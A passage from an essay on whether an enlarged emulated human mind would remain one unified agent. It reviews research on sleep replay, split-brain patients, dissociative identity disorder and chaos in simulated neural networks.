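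Replay of this kind may not preserve everything that matters to a person. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* argues that replaying typical examples can be more efficient than replaying exact experiences. That makes sense for learning to recognise chairs, but a copy who rehearsed only a typical visit from her sister might slowly forget the quarrels and odd remarks that made their relationship distinctive.

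The engineers could also duplicate the copy, run the sleep phase on the duplicate while the copy keeps working, and then combine the two. Suppose a connection starts with a strength of 10. The sleeping duplicate reduces it to 8, while the waking copy learns something that raises it to 12. Adding both changes brings it back to 10, but the new learning might have gone differently if the connection had already been at 8. The longer the two run separately, the more conflicts like this there will be.

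It would be safer to keep ordinary sleep and speed it up. If the copy lives at normal speed by day and runs a thousand times faster at night, in a simulated body that speeds up with her, her brain goes through eight hours of sleep in 29 seconds. The engineers don't need to know what sleep is for, because they haven't removed any part of it. Abolishing sleep would then save only half a minute a day. They would have a stronger reason to abolish it if she also worked at a thousand times normal speed, since sleep would again take up a third of her time.

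## Split-brain patients and the unity of action

If the engineers enlarge the copy's cortex but not her corpus callosum, her hemispheres will have far fewer connections between them, for their size, than the nurse's do. Since the early 1940s, surgeons have gone further in people with severe epilepsy, cutting the callosum so that a seizure in one hemisphere can't spread to the other. They sometimes also cut smaller bundles that join the hemispheres, but they leave the brainstem whole.

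After recovering from surgery, the patients talk and behave normally, their IQ is unchanged, and they have their usual sense of self, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*. Researchers needed special experiments to find out what the patients had lost.

### The shovel and the chicken

The experiments rely on the brain's crossed wiring. When you look straight ahead, what you see to the left of centre goes to your right hemisphere, and what you see to the right goes to your left. An experimenter can therefore send a picture to one hemisphere by flashing it on one side, too briefly for the eyes to move towards it. Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand and receives touch signals from it. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

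Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began these tests in the 1960s. In 1967 they reported on three patients who, according to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*, could easily name objects they saw on the right or held in the right hand, but not objects on the left. The right hemisphere still recognised those objects. In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, the psychologist Michael Miller gives the example of a patient with a comb in his left hand who can't say what it is but combs his hair when asked to use it.

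In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. They flashed a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to the pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, presumably for the snow. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had received only the claw. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, P.S. replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

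He could see that he had pointed to a shovel, and he came up with a plausible reason without meaning to deceive anyone. The nurse's copy might do the same if one part of her enlarged cortex started an action and another part controlled her speech. Her explanations could then make her actions sound unified even if they weren't.

### Divided perception in an undivided mind?

For decades, textbooks used results like these to argue that a split brain contains two minds. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, disagreed. They ran five experiments with two patients whose scans confirmed that the callosum was completely cut. The patients had to say or point to where a shape had appeared, identify it, or compare it with another. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes the experiments as variations on one theme.

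As in the older studies, the patients couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could report that a shape was present anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance on its location, orientation and identity. Whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech made no difference to their performance, even when they felt confident, which Pinto and colleagues treat as a sign of conscious perception. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

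Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offer three other explanations. Each hemisphere can guide either arm in simple pointing, so the "wrong" hand may not need information from the other hemisphere. The midbrain, which surgeons don't cut, may carry rough information about location. And the hemispheres may communicate by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere moves the eyes or face slightly and the other detects the movement.

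A patient known as L.B. shows how cross-cueing might work. When experimenters flashed a digit from 2 to 9 on his left, he could name it, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". His left hemisphere apparently did the counting, and some signal from the right hemisphere stopped it at the correct number.

This method needs very little communication. Picking out one of N equally likely options takes

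log₂ N bits

so L.B. needed only 3 bits for his eight digits. Even a choice among a million plans takes only about 20 bits. By contrast, a crude picture made of 100 by 100 black or white dots can take 10,000. This may be why split-brain patients can agree on an action much more easily than they can compare two pictures.

It can also make the hemispheres look better integrated than they are. When a patient known as J.W. saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top, and he never drew a hot dog.

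Pinto and colleagues replied that their patients pointed about equally fast with either hand, which leaves little time for cross-cueing. Volz and colleagues think years of practice could make cross-cueing very fast, and they note that response times for several of the spoken tests weren't reported. They also cite a 1994 experiment in which patients searched for a target among other shapes. The patients were about twice as fast when the shapes were divided between the two sides, while healthy people were no faster, which suggests that the patients' hemispheres searched separately.

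Separate searching doesn't prove that there are two conscious minds, though, because healthy brains also do many things in parallel without awareness. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who came from both sides of the debate, agreed in their 2020 review *Split-Brain* that the evidence couldn't settle the question. They proposed a test in which a patient chooses one of four options by imagining something, while a brain scanner reads each hemisphere's choice separately. If the two choices were independent, they would match ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts (0.25¹⁰). The options would have to be arbitrary, because two hemispheres that had both learned to prefer coffee could choose it every time without being one mind.

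The disagreement continues. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, maintain that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified. Miller's team repeated the 2017 task with some newer patients in Germany and tracked their eye movements, because a quick glance can expose both hemispheres to a picture. The team found no sign of unified control, according to the abstracts in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026).

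Time since surgery might explain part of the difference. Pinto's patients had surgery many years before testing, while the German patients with complete cuts and published results had it six months to three years before. If the hemispheres learn to work together over time, both sets of results could be correct.

### One centimetre of callosum

One of the German patients, known as B.T., had surgery at 22. His surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared him with three patients whose callosum was completely cut. In one test, they touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate the spot on the same hand, or the matching spot on the other hand.

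| Patient | Callosum left | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand | Objects named from the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| N.R. | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

B.T. passed all the tests. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass only the visual ones, because the back of the callosum mainly serves vision.

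Some of the samples are very small. N.R. named three of five objects held in his left hand, which counts as chance performance only because five trials can't show much. The strongest evidence comes from T.J., who did no better than guessing in 30 attempts to match a touch across her hands. She also struggled to copy patterns with a few coloured blocks using her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns easily with her left hand. Her explanation, like P.S.'s, fitted the information available to her left hemisphere.

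Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned the same group of patients at rest and compared their brain activity with that of 100 healthy adults. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four patients had complete cuts, one had kept about 62 per cent of the callosum, and B.T. had kept about 10 per cent. In the patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated than usual. In the other two it looked nearly normal.

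B.T. is a close match for the nurse's copy. He has a tenth of a callosum and an ordinary cortex, while she has a whole callosum and ten times the cortex, so they have about the same number of connections between the hemispheres relative to the size of the cortex. If B.T. acts as one agent, having a callosum that is narrow for her cortex needn't make her two agents.

One reason for caution is that B.T. had six years to adapt before the tests. Some earlier patients with similar remnants showed partial disconnection when doctors tested them within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues also suspect a threshold, because another patient who may have kept a smaller remnant had lasting problems. If there is a threshold, the copy could be close to it without showing symptoms. A tenth of the callosum is also still roughly 20 million fibres, so we can infer little from B.T. about a mind whose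 parts share only a few thousand.

### Do the two halves want different things?

A conflict of motives would be worse for the nurse's copy than a problem of information, such as being unable to name a comb. Some patients find that one hand works against the other. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know which clothes they want to wear, but one hand reaches for something else. They complain of a disobedient hand but don't report a second personality inside them.

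Nobody has good figures for how many patients have such conflicts or how long they last, and most of the evidence consists of individual cases. De Haan and colleagues say the conflicts occur mainly soon after surgery, although a few case reports describe some that lasted for years. Most patients later seem to get on with their lives, but researchers have rarely watched them closely outside the laboratory, so minor conflicts could have gone unnoticed.

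A few surviving fibres don't always prevent the problem. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a child who developed the syndrome after bleeding in the corpus callosum. Scans showed the child had lost most of the direct connections between the hemispheres but kept some at the front and back. The child may have fared worse than B.T. because an injury can do wider damage than a surgeon's cut.

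Researchers can test whether the hemispheres have different preferences only if the right hemisphere can understand and answer questions, as P.S.'s could. When LeDoux, Gazzaniga and their colleague Donald Wilson asked P.S. what job he wanted, he said "draughtsman" aloud. When they showed the question only to his right hemisphere, his left hand picked out letters that spelled "automobile race".

This is the best-known sign of a divided will, but it is weak evidence, because many teenagers have two ideas about their future and mention whichever comes to mind first. Stronger evidence came from asking each hemisphere to rate how much P.S. liked various people and things. He was difficult to deal with on a day when the ratings differed and calm on a day when they agreed. Two days with one boy can't show that the disagreement caused the behavior, since a bad mood might also have made the ratings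 less consistent.

In other patients, the two hemispheres have mostly agreed. In 1979 Sperry and colleagues showed photographs to the right hemispheres of two patients, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down with the left hand. The patients recognised themselves, their relatives and public figures, and the opinions they gave this way were much like those they expressed in speech. This makes sense if both hemispheres learned their likes and dislikes during the same life.

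### One body and one set of drives

A split-brain patient's hemispheres also share a body. If the left hemisphere starts the patient walking to the kitchen, the right hemisphere goes there too and sees the same kettle. The philosopher Adrian Downey argues that information can pass between the hemispheres through the body and its surroundings, and that this helps unify what the patient perceives.

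Brain scans support part of this idea. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2026), eight patients, six with complete cuts, watched films for 15 minutes. Activity in their two hemispheres became more coordinated than at rest, including in areas beyond those for the senses and movement. Two strangers watching the same film might show something similar, so this doesn't prove that the hemispheres exchange information. But it suggests that they are less likely to pursue different goals while seeing and hearing the same things.

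The hemispheres are still connected below the cortex. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, receives visual information from both sides. Holtzman and colleagues suggested in 1981 that such shared attention could explain why the hemispheres don't constantly compete for control. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a scanning study of patients, reports that some brain networks still span both hemispheres after surgery, probably through deeper structures.

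These deeper routes can't replace the callosum. All of Bekir's patients had them, but only B.T. passed the tests. In models described in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) abstract, the routes were also too weak to support widespread coordination between the hemispheres.

But they may be good enough for motives, because conveying hunger or fear takes less detail than conveying a picture. Gazzaniga showed a patient known as V.P. a frightening film on her left side, where only her right hemisphere could see it. The fear reached her left hemisphere without its cause, so she felt scared and jumpy but couldn't say what she had watched, and wondered whether she disliked the room or the experimenter.

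A single steering subsystem therefore gives both hemispheres much the same drives at the same time. When the patient is hungry, both are inclined to look for food. Hormones in the blood also reach both sides. The hemispheres can still disagree about where to eat, but these shared influences rule out many of the worst conflicts, such as one hemisphere wanting to rest for days while the other wants to exercise hard.

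### Born without a callosum, or living with one hemisphere

Some people never develop a corpus callosum. Bekir and colleagues note that these people often show none of the disconnection found after surgery, probably because their brains organise themselves differently from the start. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* is a study of eight such adults with normal intelligence. Their brain scans showed that the usual networks, which span both hemispheres, can form without a corpus callosum.

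Many people with the condition struggle with complicated problems or social situations, and some have severe disabilities, often because of other differences in the brain. But these difficulties don't resemble two agents fighting over one body. A mind that grows up with sparse connections may cope better than one that loses connections as an adult, which is another reason to enlarge an infant mind rather than the nurse's copy.

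Other people have only one working hemisphere. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults whose surgeons had removed or disconnected a hemisphere in childhood to stop seizures. The remaining hemisphere still had the familiar brain networks, and activity within each one was coordinated much as usual. Connections between networks were stronger than in people with two hemispheres. All six could talk and lead fairly ordinary lives.

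The brain can also reorganise later in life. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man six years after a stroke and surgery left him with one functioning hemisphere. The connections between all seven brain networks examined were stronger in him than in 20 healthy people. Social understanding normally draws on matching regions on both sides of the brain (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021, *Reorganization of the Social Brain*), so the remaining hemisphere has to take over work that the two usually share.

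If one hemisphere is enough to support a person, a split-brain patient has enough brain for two, which is a fair argument that the patient could have two minds. But a hemisphere that could support a mind alone doesn't necessarily have a separate one while it is part of a larger brain, because otherwise everyone would already have two minds.

Surgeons sometimes disconnect one hemisphere from the other and from most of the deeper brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* examined two such patients. Activity in the isolated hemisphere was still organised into networks, but blood flow was about 37 per cent of normal in one patient and 76 per cent in the other. The isolated hemisphere can't control movement or speech, so it's hard to know whether it has any experiences.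 These cases suggest that a large piece of cortex can sustain organised activity without being able to act on any goal. In a split-brain patient, by contrast, both hemispheres can still use the body and respond to its needs.

### How many minds?

In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a split-brain patient may have no whole number of minds, and that our ordinary idea of a single mind may not apply to such brains. He rejected all the obvious ways to count the patient's minds. He thought the right hemisphere does too many intelligent things to be a machine without a mind. The two hemispheres seem too separate in experiments to share one mind, but they seem too well integrated in daily life to be two. He also thought it would be strange if flashing pictures at someone created a second mind that lasted only as long as the experiment.

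In a 2018 book, Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. In her view, cross-cueing doesn't merge the hemispheres into one mind, just as two people who coordinate by watching each other don't come to share one mind. But neither hemisphere thinks of itself as sharing the body with someone else. When the patient says or thinks "I", it refers to the same person, who has one body and one life to be responsible for.

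Christof Koch defends a more mathematical answer, based on integrated information theory. The theory assigns each system a number, Φ, for how strongly its parts affect one another as a whole. As a surgeon cuts the callosum, Φ falls for the two hemispheres together. Once it drops below the value for a single hemisphere, one mind has become two, according to the theory. Koch thinks B.T. is still above that point. The theory is controversial. B.T.'s results are weak support for it, because the tests measured whether he could share information between his hemispheres, not how many minds he had.

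The test of unity for the nurse's copy is whether its parts work toward the same goals, so it doesn't depend on who is right. If Schechter is right, two minds can make and keep one promise to visit a sister. Even a single mind could break that promise if it were badly torn between two desires.

### Parts that share neither a body nor drives

The copy has advantages similar to a split-brain patient's. She has one simulated body and one hypothalamus, and both of her hemispheres remember the nurse's life. With as many connections for her size as B.T., she may stay as unified as he is if she has time to adjust.

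Other brain-like minds might not stay as unified. Suppose engineers put the copy's hemispheres on separate machines and give each its own robot body and its own copy of the steering subsystem. One hemisphere spends a year looking after the sister, while the other works in a hospital. One is tired when the other is rested, and each learns to care about people the other has never met.

A faster link wouldn't necessarily help. Twenty bits can pick out one of a million plans only if both hemispheres have the same list of plans, and after a year apart their lists would differ. They could send each other longer descriptions, but a hemisphere that learns what the other wants won't automatically want it too. In a person, the hemispheres' shared history and drives largely give them the same plans and wants before any message crosses the callosum.

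Engineers could test how much the connections between hemispheres matter and how much a shared body and steering subsystem matter. In one set of duplicates, they could narrow the callosum but keep a single body and steering subsystem. In another, they could leave the callosum whole but give each hemisphere its own body and steering subsystem. Every week, the two hemispheres of each duplicate would privately choose how to spend the next day. If hemispheres in the second set disagreed more often than those in the first, the engineers should worry less about the number of connections in a large mind and more about whether all its parts share a body and steering subsystem.

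## Dissociative identity disorder and division without cut fibres

Split-brain patients mostly go on acting as one person after surgeons cut the main connection between their hemispheres. By contrast, people with dissociative identity disorder report two or more identities, each with its own memories, preferences and aims, though their brains have no severed connections. If these reports are accurate, the nurse's copy could become divided even if the engineers wired her enlarged cortex perfectly.

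*Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) mentions a 31-year-old patient with an identity that claimed to be nine. The child identity reported abuse that the adult identity did not report, but had no memories of the recent past. The patients in the paper's own experiment reported between 4 and 39 identities each, and had been in treatment for an average of nearly nine years.

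### What counts as the disorder

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires two or more distinct personality states and repeated memory gaps that ordinary forgetting can't explain for a diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder. The symptoms must also cause distress or interfere with everyday life. They don't count if they are part of an accepted religious practice or if a drug or another illness causes them.

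A clinician can diagnose dissociative identity disorder without seeing one identity replace another. According to *Dissociative Disorders* (2021), memory gaps together with sudden changes in a person's sense of self and of control over their actions can be enough. Older editions of the diagnostic manual used the term "multiple personalities". The later name emphasizes changes in identity rather than a set of complete people, but it's still unclear what a "personality state" is.

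Between 95 and 100 per cent of patients with dissociative identity disorder report memory gaps for periods when another identity was in control (Huntjens, 2003, *Apparent Amnesia*).

An estimated 1 to 1.5 per cent of people have the disorder at some time in their lives, which would make it slightly more common than schizophrenia was among the Swedish conscripts. But these estimates depend on how sound the diagnosis is, which psychiatrists have argued about for decades.

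### Trauma or suggestion

According to the trauma explanation, the identities begin in early childhood, when a child suffers severe abuse or neglect and no adult helps her cope with it. She never combines her experiences into a single sense of self. *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) describes two kinds of resulting identity. A neutral identity gets on with daily life and doesn't regard the traumatic memories as its own. A trauma-related identity remembers the events as personal experiences and reacts to reminders as if it were in danger. Pierre Janet and others were already writing about a division of the personality more than a century ago (Van der Hart, 2021, *Trauma-related dissociation*).

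According to the sociocognitive explanation, the identities come from suggestion, culture and therapy. A distressed and suggestible person hears that hidden identities might explain her troubles. Her therapist asks to speak to another part of her, she answers as that part, and the therapist's interest encourages her to continue. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos reduced the role to three rules: behave like several people in one body, act as if the current one doesn't know about the others, and switch to another at a signal. Anyone who follows the second rule will seem to have amnesia without being taught to. The patient needn't be lying, because people can come to experience a role as who they really are.

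The historical evidence partly supports both sides. Doctors reported few cases before 1970 but diagnosed many thousands in the following decades, after the book and film *Sybil* made the disorder famous. Supporters of the trauma explanation reply that doctors had been missing cases, partly because patients hide their symptoms out of shame. They can also point to the nun Jeanne Fery, whose case appeared in print in 1586, long before psychotherapy. But priests exorcised Fery, so she too was among people who expected other beings to speak through her.

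Most patients report severe abuse in childhood, although Reinders and colleagues concede that independent proof is very hard to get decades later. Some diagnoses are mistaken. Coons and Milstein (1994), in *Factitious or malingered multiple personality disorder*, studied 112 consecutive admissions to a specialist clinic and concluded that about 10 per cent of patients with typical symptoms were faking them. The fakers' symptoms and identities were much like those of other patients, so a clinician can't easily detect faking by listening.

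*Dissociation and Dissociative Disorders Reconsidered* (2022) argues that neither explanation is satisfactory. Both could be partly right. Abuse might leave someone with memory gaps and violent mood swings, which a therapist or a film then helps turn into named identities.

### Does one identity know what another knows?

Huntjens and colleagues tested whether information an identity says it doesn't have still affects its responses. Each patient chose two identities, one that remembered a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Both answered questions about things like their favourite food, hobbies and best friends.

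Two weeks later, the identity without the traumatic memories memorised three new words. It then had to press "yes" when one of them appeared on a screen and "no" for any other word. The "no" words included its own answers, the other identity's answers and unrelated words. People are slightly slower to reject a word that means something to them, so a delay can reveal knowledge they don't report. The table gives the average response times in milliseconds.

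| Group | Unrelated words | Other identity's answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 patients | 462 | 487 | 491 |
| 23 amateur actors pretending to have the disorder | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| 27 healthy women | 449 | 452 | 480 |

(The healthy women had only one identity, so they saw more unrelated words in place of another identity's answers.)

The patients rated the other identity's answers as not much more relevant to them than unrelated words. But they took 26 milliseconds longer to reject those answers than to reject unrelated words, almost the same delay as for their own answers. If they had real amnesia, they should have shown no delay.

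The study tested only nine patients. Their delay for their own answers was meant to show that the test worked, but it could have been due to chance. The actors also showed a 26-millisecond delay, even though the researchers had told them to hide what they knew. The test therefore suggests that information passed between identities, but it can't distinguish a patient who sincerely feels she doesn't know something from one who is pretending. Huntjens and colleagues suspect that the feeling is sincere.

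A later experiment separates patients from pretenders more clearly. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, told two identities in each patient different short stories. All 12 patients said they had no memory of what happened to the other identity. Yet they recognised 35 per cent of the sentences from its story, compared with 67 per cent from their own. People who had never heard the story recognised 2 per cent, and actors pretending to have amnesia reported recognising only 1 per cent. The patients' responses therefore differed from those of both comparison groups.

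The patients' scores varied widely around the average. *Correction* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2026) doubled the published figure for this variation, so some patients probably recognised most of the other identity's story and others almost none.

Reinders and colleagues suggest that amnesia may exist only for personally relevant information, and mainly between neutral and trauma-related identities. A story about ducks is unlikely to be personally relevant. *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024) tested this suggestion in 14 patients, using trauma-related words from each patient's own identities. It found no difference in reaction times between words from the identity that avoids the trauma and words from the one that remembers it. The paper favours the trauma explanation, but it recommends replacing the term "inter-identity amnesia" with "inter-identity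 avoidance". Researchers on both sides therefore now doubt that a barrier separates the identities' memories.

### Can healthy people imitate the identities?

Reinders and colleagues compared 11 women with the disorder to 18 healthy women who had practised a neutral identity and a trauma-related one for at least two weeks. In each identity, the women listened to two-minute recordings about a neutral memory and a traumatic one in a brain scanner. The healthy women had no history of trauma, so they used their most painful memory instead.

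The patients' heart rates and brain activity differed between the two identities in ways that the healthy women didn't reproduce. Patients had more activity in deep regions such as the amygdala in the trauma-related identity, and more in parts of the cortex in the neutral one. The 8 less fantasy-prone healthy women imitated the patients more closely than the 10 more fantasy-prone women did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fantasy produced the disorder. Reinders and colleagues concluded that the disorder doesn't have a sociocultural origin.

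That conclusion is too strong. A healthy woman's most painful memory may be much milder than a memory of childhood abuse, so the scans may reflect the difference between severe and ordinary distress. The healthy women also had only weeks of practice, whereas a patient may have lived with her identities for decades. Reinders and colleagues answer that, according to Spanos, a few suggestions are enough. This is a fair reply to Spanos, but not to someone who thinks the role deepens over the years. Even a real difference between two states doesn't show what originally caused them.

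A better test would ask people who have been through severe trauma but don't have the disorder to play the identities. Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder*, scanned 14 patients, 14 actors playing the identities, 14 healthy people and 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the last group didn't play any identities. Everyone saw words chosen for them personally. In one task they judged whether a word applied to them, and in the other they only checked it for a capital letter, as in "asSault".

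The patients responded more slowly than the other groups. When they had to think about whether a word applied to them, activity rose in frontal and parietal areas that help control attention and memory. Strouza and colleagues interpret this as an effort to avoid painful knowledge. But they had predicted higher brain activity in the capital-letter task, and they found the reverse. Some of their results also depend on a lenient statistical threshold. The study is consistent with avoidance, but a person could learn to avoid a memory under either explanation.

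### Do the identities want different things?

None of these experiments tracked what each identity tried to achieve. Clinicians describe patients in whom one identity keeps a job while another drinks, or one books a therapy session and another cancels it. Such behaviour would be a clear failure to act as one agent. But the evidence is mostly reports by patients and their therapists, and there seems to be no good record of what each identity does over months.

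Huntjens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one identity learned to associate neutral words with something pleasant or unpleasant. Another identity, which reported no memory of this, showed the same likes and dislikes. This suggests that at least some newly learned values pass between identities, although a slight liking for a word is very different from a life goal.

The patients also kept to a plan. In the reaction-time study, most of them came to three sessions held a week apart and changed identity when asked. This is weak evidence of unity, because the researchers chose patients who were stable enough to do this. Marsh and colleagues excluded seven of their original 19 patients, including three who couldn't switch and three in whom a third identity interfered.

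An invented example shows how an intact brain could produce conflicting aims. Suppose the nurse has two strong memories of her sister. The sister once sat beside her hospital bed for a week, which adds 3 to the nurse's wish to see her, and once failed to repay a loan, which subtracts 2. When the nurse remembers both, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and she visits. In a state where she can recall only the loan, the total is −2, and she cancels. Her drives and connections are the same in both states. Everyone's memory varies a little like this with mood, but a person who remembers cancelling can notice the inconsistency and apologise.

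Reports of conflict can also describe ordinary mixed feelings. Pietkiewicz, Bańbura-Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder*, interviewed six women whose diagnosis turned out to be wrong. The idea of separate parts had helped them justify their confusion and conflicting feelings, and what they learned about the disorder affected their symptoms. Some were disappointed or angry to lose the diagnosis.

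### What changes in therapy

Therapists usually start by helping the patient stay safe and control their emotions, then address the traumatic memories, and then try to bring the identities together. The 2011 guidelines of the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation say therapists should hold the whole person responsible for what any identity does. They describe complete fusion into one identity as the most stable outcome, but note that many patients can't achieve it or don't want it. These patients' identities may instead learn to share memories and agree on decisions.

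Strouza and colleagues suggest that treatment could start with patients' avoidance of painful knowledge. They also propose studying neurofeedback, in which patients in a scanner would watch their own brain activity and learn to change it. Success would show that patients can stop avoiding a memory, but not that their identities have merged. Gerge, Rudstam and Söndergaard (2025) say in *Neuroscience-based relational art therapy and deep brain reorienting* that the evidence for art therapy is still limited.

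After successful integration, a patient treats all her memories and actions as her own, without any surgery to add nerve fibres. She may have joined parts of herself that were separate, as the trauma explanation implies, or given up a role, as the sociocognitive explanation implies. Because both explanations fit this outcome, it wouldn't settle the argument about causes.

### Unity needs more than wiring

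If the trauma explanation is right, the disorder shows that a well-connected brain can fail to act as one agent when its states don't freely share memories. The tests of amnesia weaken this conclusion but don't overturn it, because a memory that a person persistently avoids may still have little influence on her plans. The nurse's copy could have the same problem if her enlarged cortex held so many memories that different situations brought quite different ones to mind. Adding connections might not solve this, but she might be helped by a habit of checking each decision against a shared record.

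If the sociocognitive explanation is right, the patients' memories were never really separate, and the disorder shows how strongly unity depends on the way people describe themselves. Someone who believes she is several people, and whose friends and therapist agree, may stop feeling bound by a promise that "another" identity made. Patients who are faking the disorder provide no evidence about unity.

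The sociocognitive explanation also suggests a danger in testing the copy. Engineers worried about division might ask each hemisphere for its name, question it separately and show most interest when the answers differ. This would teach her the rules Spanos described for acting as more than one person. It would be safer to give her ordinary long-term projects and watch whether she undoes her own work.

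## Simulations of enlarged and altered neural networks

Researchers can easily enlarge a network of simulated neurons a hundredfold, whereas nobody can enlarge a person's cortex even tenfold. The drawback is that these networks are much simpler than a brain, but their simplicity sometimes makes it possible to calculate exactly when one will become unstable.

### Why adding neurons can cause chaos

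In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed a network in which every neuron connects to every other. Each connection has a random strength, which is as likely to be negative as positive, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The activity of neuron i changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ)

Here Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and φ is an S-shaped curve that converts a neuron's activity into its output. The first term makes activity decay, and the second lets neurons keep one another active.

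Positive and negative inputs partly cancel, so the sum of N random inputs typically grows in proportion to √N rather than N. The strength of the feedback is therefore

g = σ√N

If φ has a slope of 1 at its centre, a large network settles down when g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1. Chaotic activity never settles or repeats, and two almost identical starting states soon lead to completely different activity. For example, if a difference of one part in a million doubled every 50 milliseconds (an invented rate), it would be as large as the activity itself after 20 doublings, or one second.

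Take a network of 10,000 neurons with σ at 0.008. Its g is 0.008 × 100 = 0.8, so it is stable. With a hundred times as many neurons and the same σ, g is 0.008 × 1,000 = 8, far above the threshold. Dividing every connection by √100 = 10 restores stability:

new σ = 0.008 / 10 = 0.0008, so g = 0.0008 × 1,000 = 0.8

The nurse's copy has ten times the cortex. The threshold depends on how many inputs a neuron receives, so if each of her neurons also made ten times as many connections, the engineers would have to divide the connection strengths by √10, or about 3.2. They could leave the strengths unchanged if each neuron kept its old number of connections.

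Rescaling is harmless in a random network because no particular connection matters. But in the copy, the old connections hold her memories, and dividing them all by 3.2 might leave some memories too weak to recall. The engineers could weaken only the new connections, but then they would have to calculate how much room the old ones left below the threshold.

Changing a network in small steps may give little warning of trouble. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that the shape of the neurons' response curve determines how chaos begins as the connections are strengthened. If the curve is steepest at its centre, chaos starts weakly and grows gradually. If the curve is less steep at its centre than on either side, chaos appears suddenly and is already strong.

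*Optimal Sequence Memory in Driven Random Networks* (2018) reports that changing external input suppresses chaos, so the connections can be considerably stronger before the network becomes chaotic. A network could therefore be stable with changing input but chaotic without it, which suggests that engineers should test the copy both when she is busy and when she has little to see or do.

Enlarging a chaotic neural network doesn't by itself make small differences in its activity grow faster. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, calculated how fast such differences grow or shrink in every possible direction. The number of directions in which differences grow rose in proportion to the network's size, but the range of growth rates stayed the same. The activity also stayed within a much smaller set of patterns than the number of neurons would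 allow.

### Chaos in a healthy brain

Chaotic activity may be normal in a brain. Neurons in a healthy cortex fire at irregular times, and *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (Kadmon and Sompolinsky, 2015) notes that earlier studies attributed this irregularity to chaos within the brain's own circuits.

*Chaos in Neuronal Networks with Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Activity* (van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1996) explains neurons' irregular firing by an approximate balance between the inputs that excite a neuron and those that inhibit it. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs of each kind, each with a strength of 0.01, and a tenth of them are active at any moment. On average, excitation adds up to 10 and inhibition to −10, so they cancel. Chance variation in how many inputs are active makes the total fluctuate around zero by about 0.4. If the neuron fires when its total input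 reaches 1, it fires only occasionally and at unpredictable times.

If the neuron receives a hundred times as many inputs, each a tenth as strong, excitation and inhibition each rise from 10 to 100. The fluctuation stays at 0.4, so the neuron behaves as before, but the balance has to be more exact. If inhibition falls 5 per cent short, the surplus excitation is 0.5 in the small network and 5 in the large one, where it is enough to keep the neuron firing almost constantly.

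In such a network, extra excitation also drives the inhibitory neurons, which soon restore the balance. Adding only excitatory neurons to the copy's cortex would weaken this protection.

In a balanced network, the timing of each pulse is chaotic while the average activity of a large group of neurons stays steady, just as the gas molecules in a tyre move chaotically while the pressure stays the same. If the copy's motives depend on averages over many neurons, chaotic pulse timing needn't disturb them.

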